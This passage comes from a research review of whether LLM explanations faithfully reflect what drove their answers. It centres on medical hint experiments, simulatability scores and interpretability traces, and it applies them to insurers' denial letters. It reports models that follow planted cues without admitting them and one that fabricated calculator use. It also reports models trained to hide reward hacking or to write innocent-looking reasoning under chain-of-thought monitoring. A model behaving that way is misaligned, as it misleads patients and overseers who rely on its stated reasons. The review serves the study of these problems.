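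**Ratings by doctors and lay people.** Five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' replies to 30 posts from a medical forum, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The physicians scored ChatGPT highest for medical accuracy, at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay raters trusted all three about equally (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83) and found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand. The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to follow.

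The paper describes the physicians as assessing faithfulness, but they rated logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. None of these ratings shows what produced a reply, so they measure plausibility and correctness instead. The lay raters had a mean age of about 25 and were mostly students or graduates, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of older patients. Only Claude's replies had a length limit, which may have lowered its completeness score.

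With 100 questions, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show that wrong hints had a large effect, but not to rank the models.

### Which cues models follow and which they mention

A bare "Hint:" is only one way to influence an answer. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, put seven kinds of hint into 1,804 medical questions:

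- an appeal to clinical guidelines
- a suggestion from the user
- highlighting of one option
- information from a questionable source
- structured data that implies an answer
- a scoring rule that favours one option
- a statement that the model had given this answer before

Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options, and each question also had a version without a hint. Ji and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several Chinese open models, and scored them on resistance and acknowledgement. Resistance is the share of hinted runs in which the model did not switch from its original answer to the hinted one. Acknowledgement measures whether the model's reasoning refers to the hint in the runs where it did switch.

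Ji and colleagues probably calculated acknowledgement by dividing by the number of runs in which the model switched its answer, although their printed formula divides by all hinted runs. Under the printed formula, a model that never followed a hint would score zero, and QwQ-32B's score of up to 84% would mean that it switched its answer in at least 84% of the runs concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model's resistance as above average.

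GPT-4o resisted hints relatively well, but its reasoning acknowledged only 20% to 30% of them. Reasoning was least likely to mention structured data and the model's supposed earlier answer, with average acknowledgement below 10%. However, the earlier answer rarely changed the model's choice, so the average for that cue comes from relatively few switches. Young also found the lowest acknowledgement, 35.5%, for hints about an earlier answer.

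In the newest and largest medical experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*) gave 8,627 questions to GPT-5.4 and two open models. They added either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked whether the response mentioned this added text.

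| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion gave the models no medical reason to change their answers, yet it led them to the planted answer more often than the false evidence did, and their responses mentioned it less often. The omission figures include runs in which the model ignored the cue, but Linzmayer and Elhadad also report what share of the responses that didn't mention the cue had adopted the planted answer. For GPT-5.4, this share was 61% after an assertion and 2% after false evidence, so when it didn't mention the false evidence, it had usually rejected it. Multiplying these shares by the omission rates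 shows that GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer without mentioning the cue in about 53% of all responses to an assertion and about 1% of all responses to false evidence.

The two open models also show their reasoning, which mentioned the cue far more often than their responses did. To test whether the cue still shaped the reasoning when it went unmentioned, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 of the smallest model's chains of thought that had reached the planted answer without naming the cue. They cut each chain at various points, pasted the first part under the original question with no cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. The longer the pasted part, the more often the model reached the planted answer. The cue therefore influenced the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it, although some of the rise, particularly after bare assertions, may have occurred only because any chain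 of thought reveals its conclusion near the end.

The researchers also asked a weaker LLM to identify answers influenced by something outside the clinical evidence. It caught 78% of them when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and wrongly flagged 5% of the uninfluenced answers. When it read the models' responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model. The 78% figure is optimistic because the researchers wrote the checker's instructions after studying the same data. Still, if a model's developer withholds its full reasoning, an insurer or hospital that buys the model would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the responses.

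### Influences that arrive with the patient's message

Real messages contain cues that no researcher planted. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of edit to patients' messages, all meant to preserve the medical facts. The edits included swapping or removing gender, making the tone uncertain or dramatic, and adding exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model then advised the patients in 208 cases.

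Editing the message changed the advice about whether to manage the problem at home more often than rerunning the original message did, by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Dramatic language produced the largest increase, at 12.9 points. Mistaken advice to stay at home, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by an average of 4.1 points.

The result for dramatic language is uncertain because an LLM rewrote those messages and could have made the symptoms sound worse. Extra spaces raised the rate of changed advice by 6.4 points, even though they cannot change a symptom. The models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

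The experiment measured only the advice, so it cannot show that any explanation was unfaithful. It does identify influences that an explanation could leave out. A doctor who saw only clinical reasons would have no cause to suspect that the spacing in a message had affected the advice.

### Whether the test will keep working

Mayne and colleagues object that planted-cue tests depend on models following hints, a weakness that better models will lose. Once a model stops following hints, it has no influence to disclose, and the test can no longer distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They call this the vanishing signal problem. They also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

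Linzmayer and Elhadad's results support the objection for some cues. The bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong answer by only 4 points when it came from the patient, compared with 53 points when it had no stated source and 71 when it came from an authority. As of March 2026, when GPT-5.4 was released, the signal had therefore faded only for cues that a model has reason to distrust. Later models may be harder to influence.

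One response is to stop planting cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in ordinary use, such as a model using different lines of reasoning to support the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Another response is to plant cues that look like the material a working system reads. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, hid a user's preferences in emails, work messages, notes, browsing histories and profiles. In one scenario, a model helps with a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the material reveals the user's politics. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model had supposedly called.

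Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking for a mention. They then combined this with how often answers matched the preference:

unadmitted influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

For the wrong hints in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, this score is about 39% for Claude, 74% for ChatGPT and 85% for Gemini. A model's score falls if it follows fewer cues or admits more of the ones it follows.

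In all 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it explicitly. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and users in seven models but widened it in four. An insurer therefore could not rely on such an instruction to make an LLM disclose what influenced it.

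Between 43% and 58% of answers in these results matched the planted preference, but each preference had only two sides, so a model that took sides at random would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Some matches could still be coincidences, and reasoning is not unfaithful if it omits a preference that did not affect the answer. A clearer test would reverse the planted preference and check whether the answer reverses too.

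### A version for coverage decisions

The medical experiments above use exam questions and patients' requests for advice, and Gema and colleagues' scenarios concern matters such as politics and ethics. None of them tests an insurer's decision, but the method would transfer easily. Suppose an LLM reviews requests for nursing-facility care and writes the letters. A tester could put one of three details into the data that the insurer's software supplies:

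| Planted detail | Opposite version | What the tester must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "Projected cost: high" | "Projected cost: low" | The model treats cost as a sign of how ill the patient is |
| A postcode in a poor area | A postcode in a rich area | One address is further from outpatient care, which could be a legitimate reason to approve |
| "Previous request: denied" | "Previous request: approved" | The model infers that the earlier reviewer saw medical facts missing from the file |

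The earlier denial seems the most promising cue to plant. Real files often contain one, and it is a verdict without a medical reason, like the bare assertions that GPT-5.4 followed and seldom mentioned.

The tester would run each version 50 times, along with a version containing an irrelevant line, such as a reference number, to see whether any added text changes the decision. Suppose the model refuses 20 times with the irrelevant line and 35 times with the earlier denial. The denial then accounts for about 15 extra refusals. The tester can't tell which of the 35 these are, but if only five of the letters mention the denial, at least about ten must have left out something that changed the outcome. People should read the letters, because searching for a list of phrases could miss wording such as "our earlier decision stands".

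As with deletions, the planted detail has to reach whatever makes the decision. If a separate predictor decides, the tester would change the predictor's inputs and check whether the letter reflects the change. If a human reviewer decides, the tester could give reviewers invented files and vary the software's recommendation at random. If reviewers refuse more often when the software recommends refusal, their letters should mention the recommendation.

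## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the next decision

A reader of the letter about day 16 could use it to guess how the insurer would treat other patients. Since the letter cites walking, the reader would expect the insurer to keep paying for an otherwise identical patient who cannot walk, and to refuse one who walks 50 feet but lives alone. Both guesses are wrong, because the insurer's predictor does not use walking and adds two days for living alone. A reader of the faithful letter, which cites the predicted stay and the daughter, would get both right.

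Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's decisions on similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this in LLMs and found that simulatability did not correlate with how plausible the explanations were. But an observer may predict well without any explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy. Their results are the strongest evidence so far in favour of models' explanations.

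### How the test works

1. A model reads a short description of a case, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers find a real case in the same dataset that differs in one or two recorded features.
3. A second LLM, which I will call the guesser to keep it apart from the insurer's predictor, sees the first case, the model's answer and the new case. It guesses how the model will answer the new case.
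4. The guesser tries again with the model's explanation in front of it.
5. The model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

In one pair from the heart disease data, the first patient is a man in his forties with normal blood pressure, normal cholesterol and chest pain that is not typical of heart trouble. The model's answer is that he does not have heart disease, and its explanation lists the type of chest pain first. The second patient differs only in having high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. The guesser must judge from the explanation whether those two changes would outweigh the reassuring type of pain.

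Mayne and colleagues call their score Normalized Simulatability Gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a guesser's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, because the guesser made 30 errors per 100 guesses without explanations and nine fewer with them. If accuracy had started at 0.90, the same nine-point increase would be a gain of 90%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the guesses worse.

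Even an ideal explanation could not help someone predict a model's answers with 100% accuracy, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum accuracy for two models by asking them each question repeatedly. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would be correct 77.8% of the time for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

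### Results for 18 models

The experiment used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical: heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. The other four concern income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five LLMs served as guessers, and Mayne and colleagues averaged the results across them. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of the models.

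| Model | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation | Normalized gain | Pairs where all five guessers were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
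| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain was highest on the diabetes dataset, at 42.8%, and lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Heart disease and breast cancer fall in between, but the paper plots their gains without giving the figures. On the moral dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, with Gemma 3 12B at −30.4%.

These gains do not measure whether the diagnoses were right. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro identified heart disease correctly only 56% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Higher stated confidence did not mean higher accuracy. Across the six datasets with known answers, the models were right 57% of the time when they reported high confidence and 68% when they reported low confidence, which was rare. Yet explanations given with high confidence improved the guesses more, by 11.9 points compared with 4.5. Such an explanation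 could therefore help a doctor predict how the model would treat the next patient even if the model's advice was wrong.

### Whether a model knows something that outsiders do not

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help the guesser more than another model's would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This held even for the Gemma and Qwen models, which are generally weaker than the commercial models that supplied many of the replacements.

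In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior position. When the next employee had been there longer but was paid the same, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five guessers predicted each model's answer about the next employee correctly from that model's explanation and wrongly from the other's.

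The models' own explanations had a real but small advantage over the replacements, with gains of 30% to 36% compared with 28% to 33%. Explanations from a model that had no part in the decision therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain cannot count as evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves, although the replacements may have been roughly faithful by luck if different models weigh the same facts in similar ways.

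The comparison also somewhat favoured the model's own explanation, because the outside models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model whose explanation they replaced. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer to the outside model in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using identical data about that model. The model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the model predicting the other's.

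Other research is divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions about themselves fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain itself did so better than an external model could. The size of the effect matters more to a hospital or insurer than this dispute, and asking the model that made the decision seems to help only a little.

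### What an average gain can hide

Explanations can omit an important detail and still score well. Suppose a tester uses 100 pairs of patients, of which 80 differ in details that the explanations cite and 20 differ in whether the patient lives with family, which the explanations never mention. Without explanations, the guesser is right about 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. With them, it is right about 72 of the 80 but only 7 of the 20, because it assumes that family does not matter. Total accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, which removes 30% of the errors, but accuracy on the pairs that differ in the omitted detail falls by half.

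Part of the measured gain also comes from correcting the guessers' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, guessers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The paper's tables do not give the share of pairs in which the answer stayed the same. If it was three-quarters, this correction alone would account for the whole gain of four of the five guessers, and the explanations would not have helped those four spot reversals. Reversals matter most to a refused patient, because an appeal depends on knowing what would change the refusal to an approval.

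Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five guessers are wrong after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation called her executive job the dominant factor and mentioned neither race nor marital status. Yet it predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job earned less. In the breast cancer data, such failures were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

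"Misleading" may be too strong in some cases, because an explanation can meet the definition even if no guesser was right without it. The model may also have changed its answer by chance. But the rate could understate the problem, because each figure is a share of pairs, and an explanation that passes with one neighbouring patient might fail with another.

A researcher comparing two models can tolerate a rate of misleading explanations near 7%, because the average gain remains positive, but a refused patient receives one letter and cannot tell whether it is misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

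### People gain less than LLMs do

Patients and doctors may not use an explanation as well as an LLM does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of 5% by the formula above. The difference is about 14 correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

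LLMs given the same kind of task improved by about 15 or 30 points, depending on how capable they were. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the LLMs could apparently decline to guess. The LLMs' guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so LLMs are a poor substitute for people in these tests. Some volunteers did worse with an explanation. One read that delivering mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct guess.

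The guesser's ability matters even among LLMs. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations, about as often as the weaker Gemma 3 27B was with them (79.5%). Explanations raised Gemini's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and Gemma's by 11.3.

Real files, such as the tumour-board files Turk used, are also far longer than the cases in this experiment, which had 8 to 13 features in the medical and other tabular datasets. Mayne and colleagues found that gains shrank as the second case became less like the first, and two patients with long files will rarely differ in only two ways.

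### Length, wording and model size

A letter could avoid omissions by listing everything in the file. The letter about day 16 would then mention the daughter, but the patient could not tell that she affected the decision and the walking did not. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied this problem in 75 models. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. In one example, describing a building as "greyish" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word.

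An older version of this test counted only the influential words that an explanation missed, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Measuring the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it fixes that, but tends to favour short explanations when few words have any influence. Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, close to the 1.4% that Siegel and colleagues found for one model and dataset. Suppose also that brief explanations mention 7 of those 14 words and 50 of the other 986, while long ones mention 13 and 500. The correlation is then 0.23 for the brief explanations and 0.10 for the long ones, even though the brief ones miss half of the influential words.

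Siegel and colleagues therefore asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted the share of influential words that the explanations mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0.5 means the explanations were no more likely to mention influential words than other words, and 1 means they mentioned all the influential words and no others. Larger models scored higher within each family.

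Mayne and colleagues found the same trend in the Qwen models, whose gains rose steadily with size from 11.0% to 35.6%, but no clear trend among commercial models. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, so a larger model does not guarantee better explanations. Siegel and colleagues note that their questions tested common sense, where the reasons people find acceptable usually lead to the right answer. A model may therefore look faithful only because it has learned to write acceptable reasons. In a coverage decision that depends on cost or on a patient's family, the acceptable reasons would differ from the ones that determine the decision.

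Rewriting can also remove useful information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth measured which sentence of a passage most influenced a model's answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template improved an LLM's guesses about the model's other answers by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into one fluent sentence, the improvement fell to about 2 points. An insurer that uses an LLM to polish its letters could lose information in the same way.

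### Why deletion tests give lower scores

Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited detail changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and Afolabi and colleagues found 10% to 12%. These results do not necessarily contradict the positive gains, because the two tests score an unchanged answer in opposite ways.

The doctor in the meningitis example would make the same diagnosis without the stiff neck, so the deletion test counts the stiff neck as a reason that did not matter. An observer who has read all four reasons would predict that the diagnosis stays the same, which the prediction test counts as a success. The doctor's explanation is equally faithful whichever test is used. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their single-word edits have the same weakness as deletions.

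The material also differs, since each fact usually appears only once in a table row but more than once in many exam questions. The scores are also closer than they first appear. A gain of 30% still leaves 70% of the guesser's errors, as one would expect if the explanations include some of the real reasons and omit others.

For denial letters, either test would be most useful if it focused on pairs of similar patients where the insurer approved one and refused the other. A tester could show people the refused patient's letter and ask which difference between the patients led to the approval. Readers of the letter about day 16 would pick walking whenever the patients differed in walking, and they would be wrong every time.

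## Why a model can give reasons it did not use

The LLM that wrote the letter about day 16 could not have given the real reason, because the insurer never gave it the calculation. In the tests above, LLMs that made the decision themselves also left out details that had changed their answers, even though whatever produced the answer happened inside the same model. At least four causes probably contribute, and researchers have looked for some of them inside the models. Most of their evidence comes from arithmetic, science and common-sense questions, with only a few medical examples.

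### Models learn to explain and to answer separately

An LLM learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, which mostly describe how people do things. Training teaches it to answer questions by adjusting a huge set of internal numbers, and the resulting method may be one that no person uses. Neither process checks whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

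In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a clear mismatch between stated reasons and actual computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in that approximates Haiku's computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others as the model produced an answer. To check a trace, they suppressed or swapped features in Haiku itself and observed the effect on its output.

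Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the rough size of the total, and the other looks up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But carrying the 1 is the method taught in school, and the trace shows nothing like it. The look-up features also affect the model's predictions in other settings. When Haiku was completing a journal citation whose year came from adding 36 to 1959, swapping in the features for 9 + 9 changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998.

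In a medical example from the same paper, the explanation was more faithful. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku proposed asking about visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. The prompt never used that word, but features for preeclampsia were active in the model. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku proposed asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem. The explanation therefore named a real step in the computation, although it did not mention that pregnancy had the most influence, followed by blood pressure.

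In a second medical case, involving a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku recommended asking about chest pain and listed heart conditions that the pain could indicate. The researchers could not tell from the trace whether the model had weighed those conditions against each other.

These examples show that both kinds of explanation occur, but not how often each occurs. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

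### Training on approval favours acceptable reasons

The people who rate a model's responses during training see the text but not the computation. Suppose a rater who doesn't know how the insurer decided compares a letter that cites the patient's walking with one that cites the patient's daughter. The rater would very likely prefer the first, and training would then make medical-sounding reasons more common. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that when someone prompts an ordinary model to reason step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

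The direct evidence comes from harsher training than this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues that based the training reward partly on what a monitor found in the model's reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. That training also penalised any mention of the flaws, and afterwards the model did not disclose its motive when asked. Yet an internal feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations checked. The model had a habit of following a poem with a rhyme about the poem, which it treated as a way to score higher. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of that rhyme from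 about 48% to 12%.

Ordinary approval training does not single out one fact for concealment, and its overall effect may even be good. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tested this with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another:

1. The researchers run the model on a question and save its internal values for every word at every layer, or stage of computation.
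2. They replace a few key words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again.
3. They repeat the second run many times, each time pasting in the saved values for one word at one layer. They record how far this restores the original answer's probability, which gives a map of where the answer came from.
4. They make a second map in the same way for the text of the explanation.
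5. They compare the maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The experiment tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on three sets of common-sense and logic questions, none of them medical. Each size had a version tuned to follow instructions and an untuned version. The tuned version scored higher in all nine comparisons, averaging 0.36 against 0.21. The prompts may explain part of this gap, because they included three worked examples for the untuned models and none for the tuned ones. McMillan and colleagues found a similar advantage for tuned models on medical questions, using a different test.

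This score also ignores what the explanation says. Suppose an LLM's refusal and its letter both depended on the words "lives with a daughter". The two maps would match even if the letter mentioned only walking. The result therefore suggests that tuned models draw on similar parts of the input when they answer and when they explain, but it doesn't show whether the explanations report those parts accurately.

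### A fixed outcome attracts supporting facts

A model that has to justify a given result can work backwards from it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They told it that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. A trace of the model's internal computation showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

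But on a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the person suggested. When the problem needed the cosine and the person suggested no answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation. In these three cases, Haiku's reasoning was faithful only when it could do the calculation.

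An LLM that drafts a denial letter after someone else has decided is always told the answer first. The record of a 16-day stay will contain facts that favour going home, such as the patient walking 50 feet, and others that favour staying, such as a recent fall or a slow-healing wound. An LLM told that the insurer refused coverage can cite the facts that favour going home, but if told the insurer had approved, it could have used the others to write an equally convincing letter. A human clerk with the same instructions could do the same, so this cause of unfaithful explanations would remain even if the LLM could report its own computation perfectly.

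### A short text cannot list everything

The predictor in the day-16 example has four inputs, which a letter could easily state, but an LLM's answer depends on far more. Barez and colleagues argue that LLMs spread their computation over many components in parallel, while an explanation has to go through one step at a time, so it is at best partial. A model may also reach the same answer by several routes at once. In their example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might remember that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for square roots and match the question to similar ones. Deleting the written step "144 = 12 × 12" would then not change the answer.

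In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried to get round that problem by removing the knowledge itself. They had four small models write reasoning for multiple-choice questions on science, sport and general knowledge. For each sentence of reasoning, they trained a copy of the model until it was less likely to produce that sentence, changing only the weights thought to store facts. They then asked the altered copy the same question and made it answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably been relying on what the sentence expressed.

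They also ran an older test that inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning without changing the model. The table shows the range of results across four sets of questions.

| Model | Answer changed after unlearning at least one sentence | Answer changed after an inserted mistake | Other questions' answers changed by each unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29–44% | 16–32% | 2–4% |
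| Llama 3.2 3B | 64–71% | 31–65% | 2–4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40–60% | 30–37% | 2–5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22–54% | 28–52% | 0.5–3% |

The last column is a check for unintended damage from unlearning. The reasoning had about five sentences per question, so this damage had about five chances to change each answer. If each unlearning changes 3% of answers regardless of what the sentence says, five would change about 14%. Most of the results are well above 14%, so the written reasoning often contains something the model uses.

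Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as a lower bound because unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentences by only 19% to 72% on average, and because a model with several ways to reach an answer could lose one and still reach it. They counted only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, so the results do not cover problems it can solve only by writing out the steps.

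They also asked people to rate how strongly individual sentences supported the model's answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the sentence, so a reader who sees several true reasons has little idea which mattered. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* did find a positive relationship between plausibility and its own faithfulness score, but GPT-4o rated the plausibility, and the paper compared only six models.

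A letter has to leave out some of the thousands of tiny influences on a decision, but the patient needs to know about any detail that would have reversed the decision if it had been different. Mentioning that detail usually takes only one more sentence.

### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on these causes and the planted-cue results to argue that a chain of thought, without further checks, is not sufficient evidence of how a model works. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is correct, the model's answer depends on the steps it gives, and it discloses all the relevant causes. Current chains of thought often fail at least one of these requirements. Barez and colleagues are worried partly because researchers already treat chains of thought as sufficient evidence. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains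 of thought, they estimate that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

One of the requirements seems too strict. Under it, a stated reason is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. If the doctor diagnoses meningitis from four separate signs, all four would count as irrelevant, although each is a good reason for the diagnosis.

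On one view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data but explain it with textbook medicine, which a doctor could check against the patient. Such an explanation can help the doctor judge whether the diagnosis is right, but it doesn't help them predict when the tool will fail. It also doesn't help a patient work out what evidence would change a refusal of coverage.

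Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, reply that planted-cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. In their experiments on non-medical questions, at least 80% of the small models' hint-driven answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then tested whether that reasoning still mattered. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, placed it under the original question without the hint, and measured the probability of the hinted answer:

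effect through the reasoning = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had influenced the answers partly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it, much as Linzmayer and Elhadad found with medical questions. This is good evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer. But reasoning that argues for answer B will naturally make B more likely, and a reader still could not learn from it that a professor had favoured B.

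Their second argument is weaker. They generated 128 responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out for lack of room, but they drew more responses rather than asking for longer ones. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 90% over 16 attempts. A patient receives only one letter, not 16. For the other two small models the chance stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

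The LLM that judged whether the reasoning mentioned a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's wording and got the same results. Their result for repeated attempts is more vulnerable to the judge's errors, because each of the 16 attempts is another chance for it to report a mention that isn't there.

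The case for trusting chains of thought is stronger on hard problems. A model can do only limited computation before each token, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and a false step will often produce a wrong answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into language. But the text may still not contain all of the computation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when given meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation.

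This defence covers reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but a denial letter written after the decision cannot have been a necessary step in reaching it.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using them for communication. Leaving out a decisive detail makes an explanation less faithful, even if the model left it out for lack of space.

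### Self-knowledge in people and models

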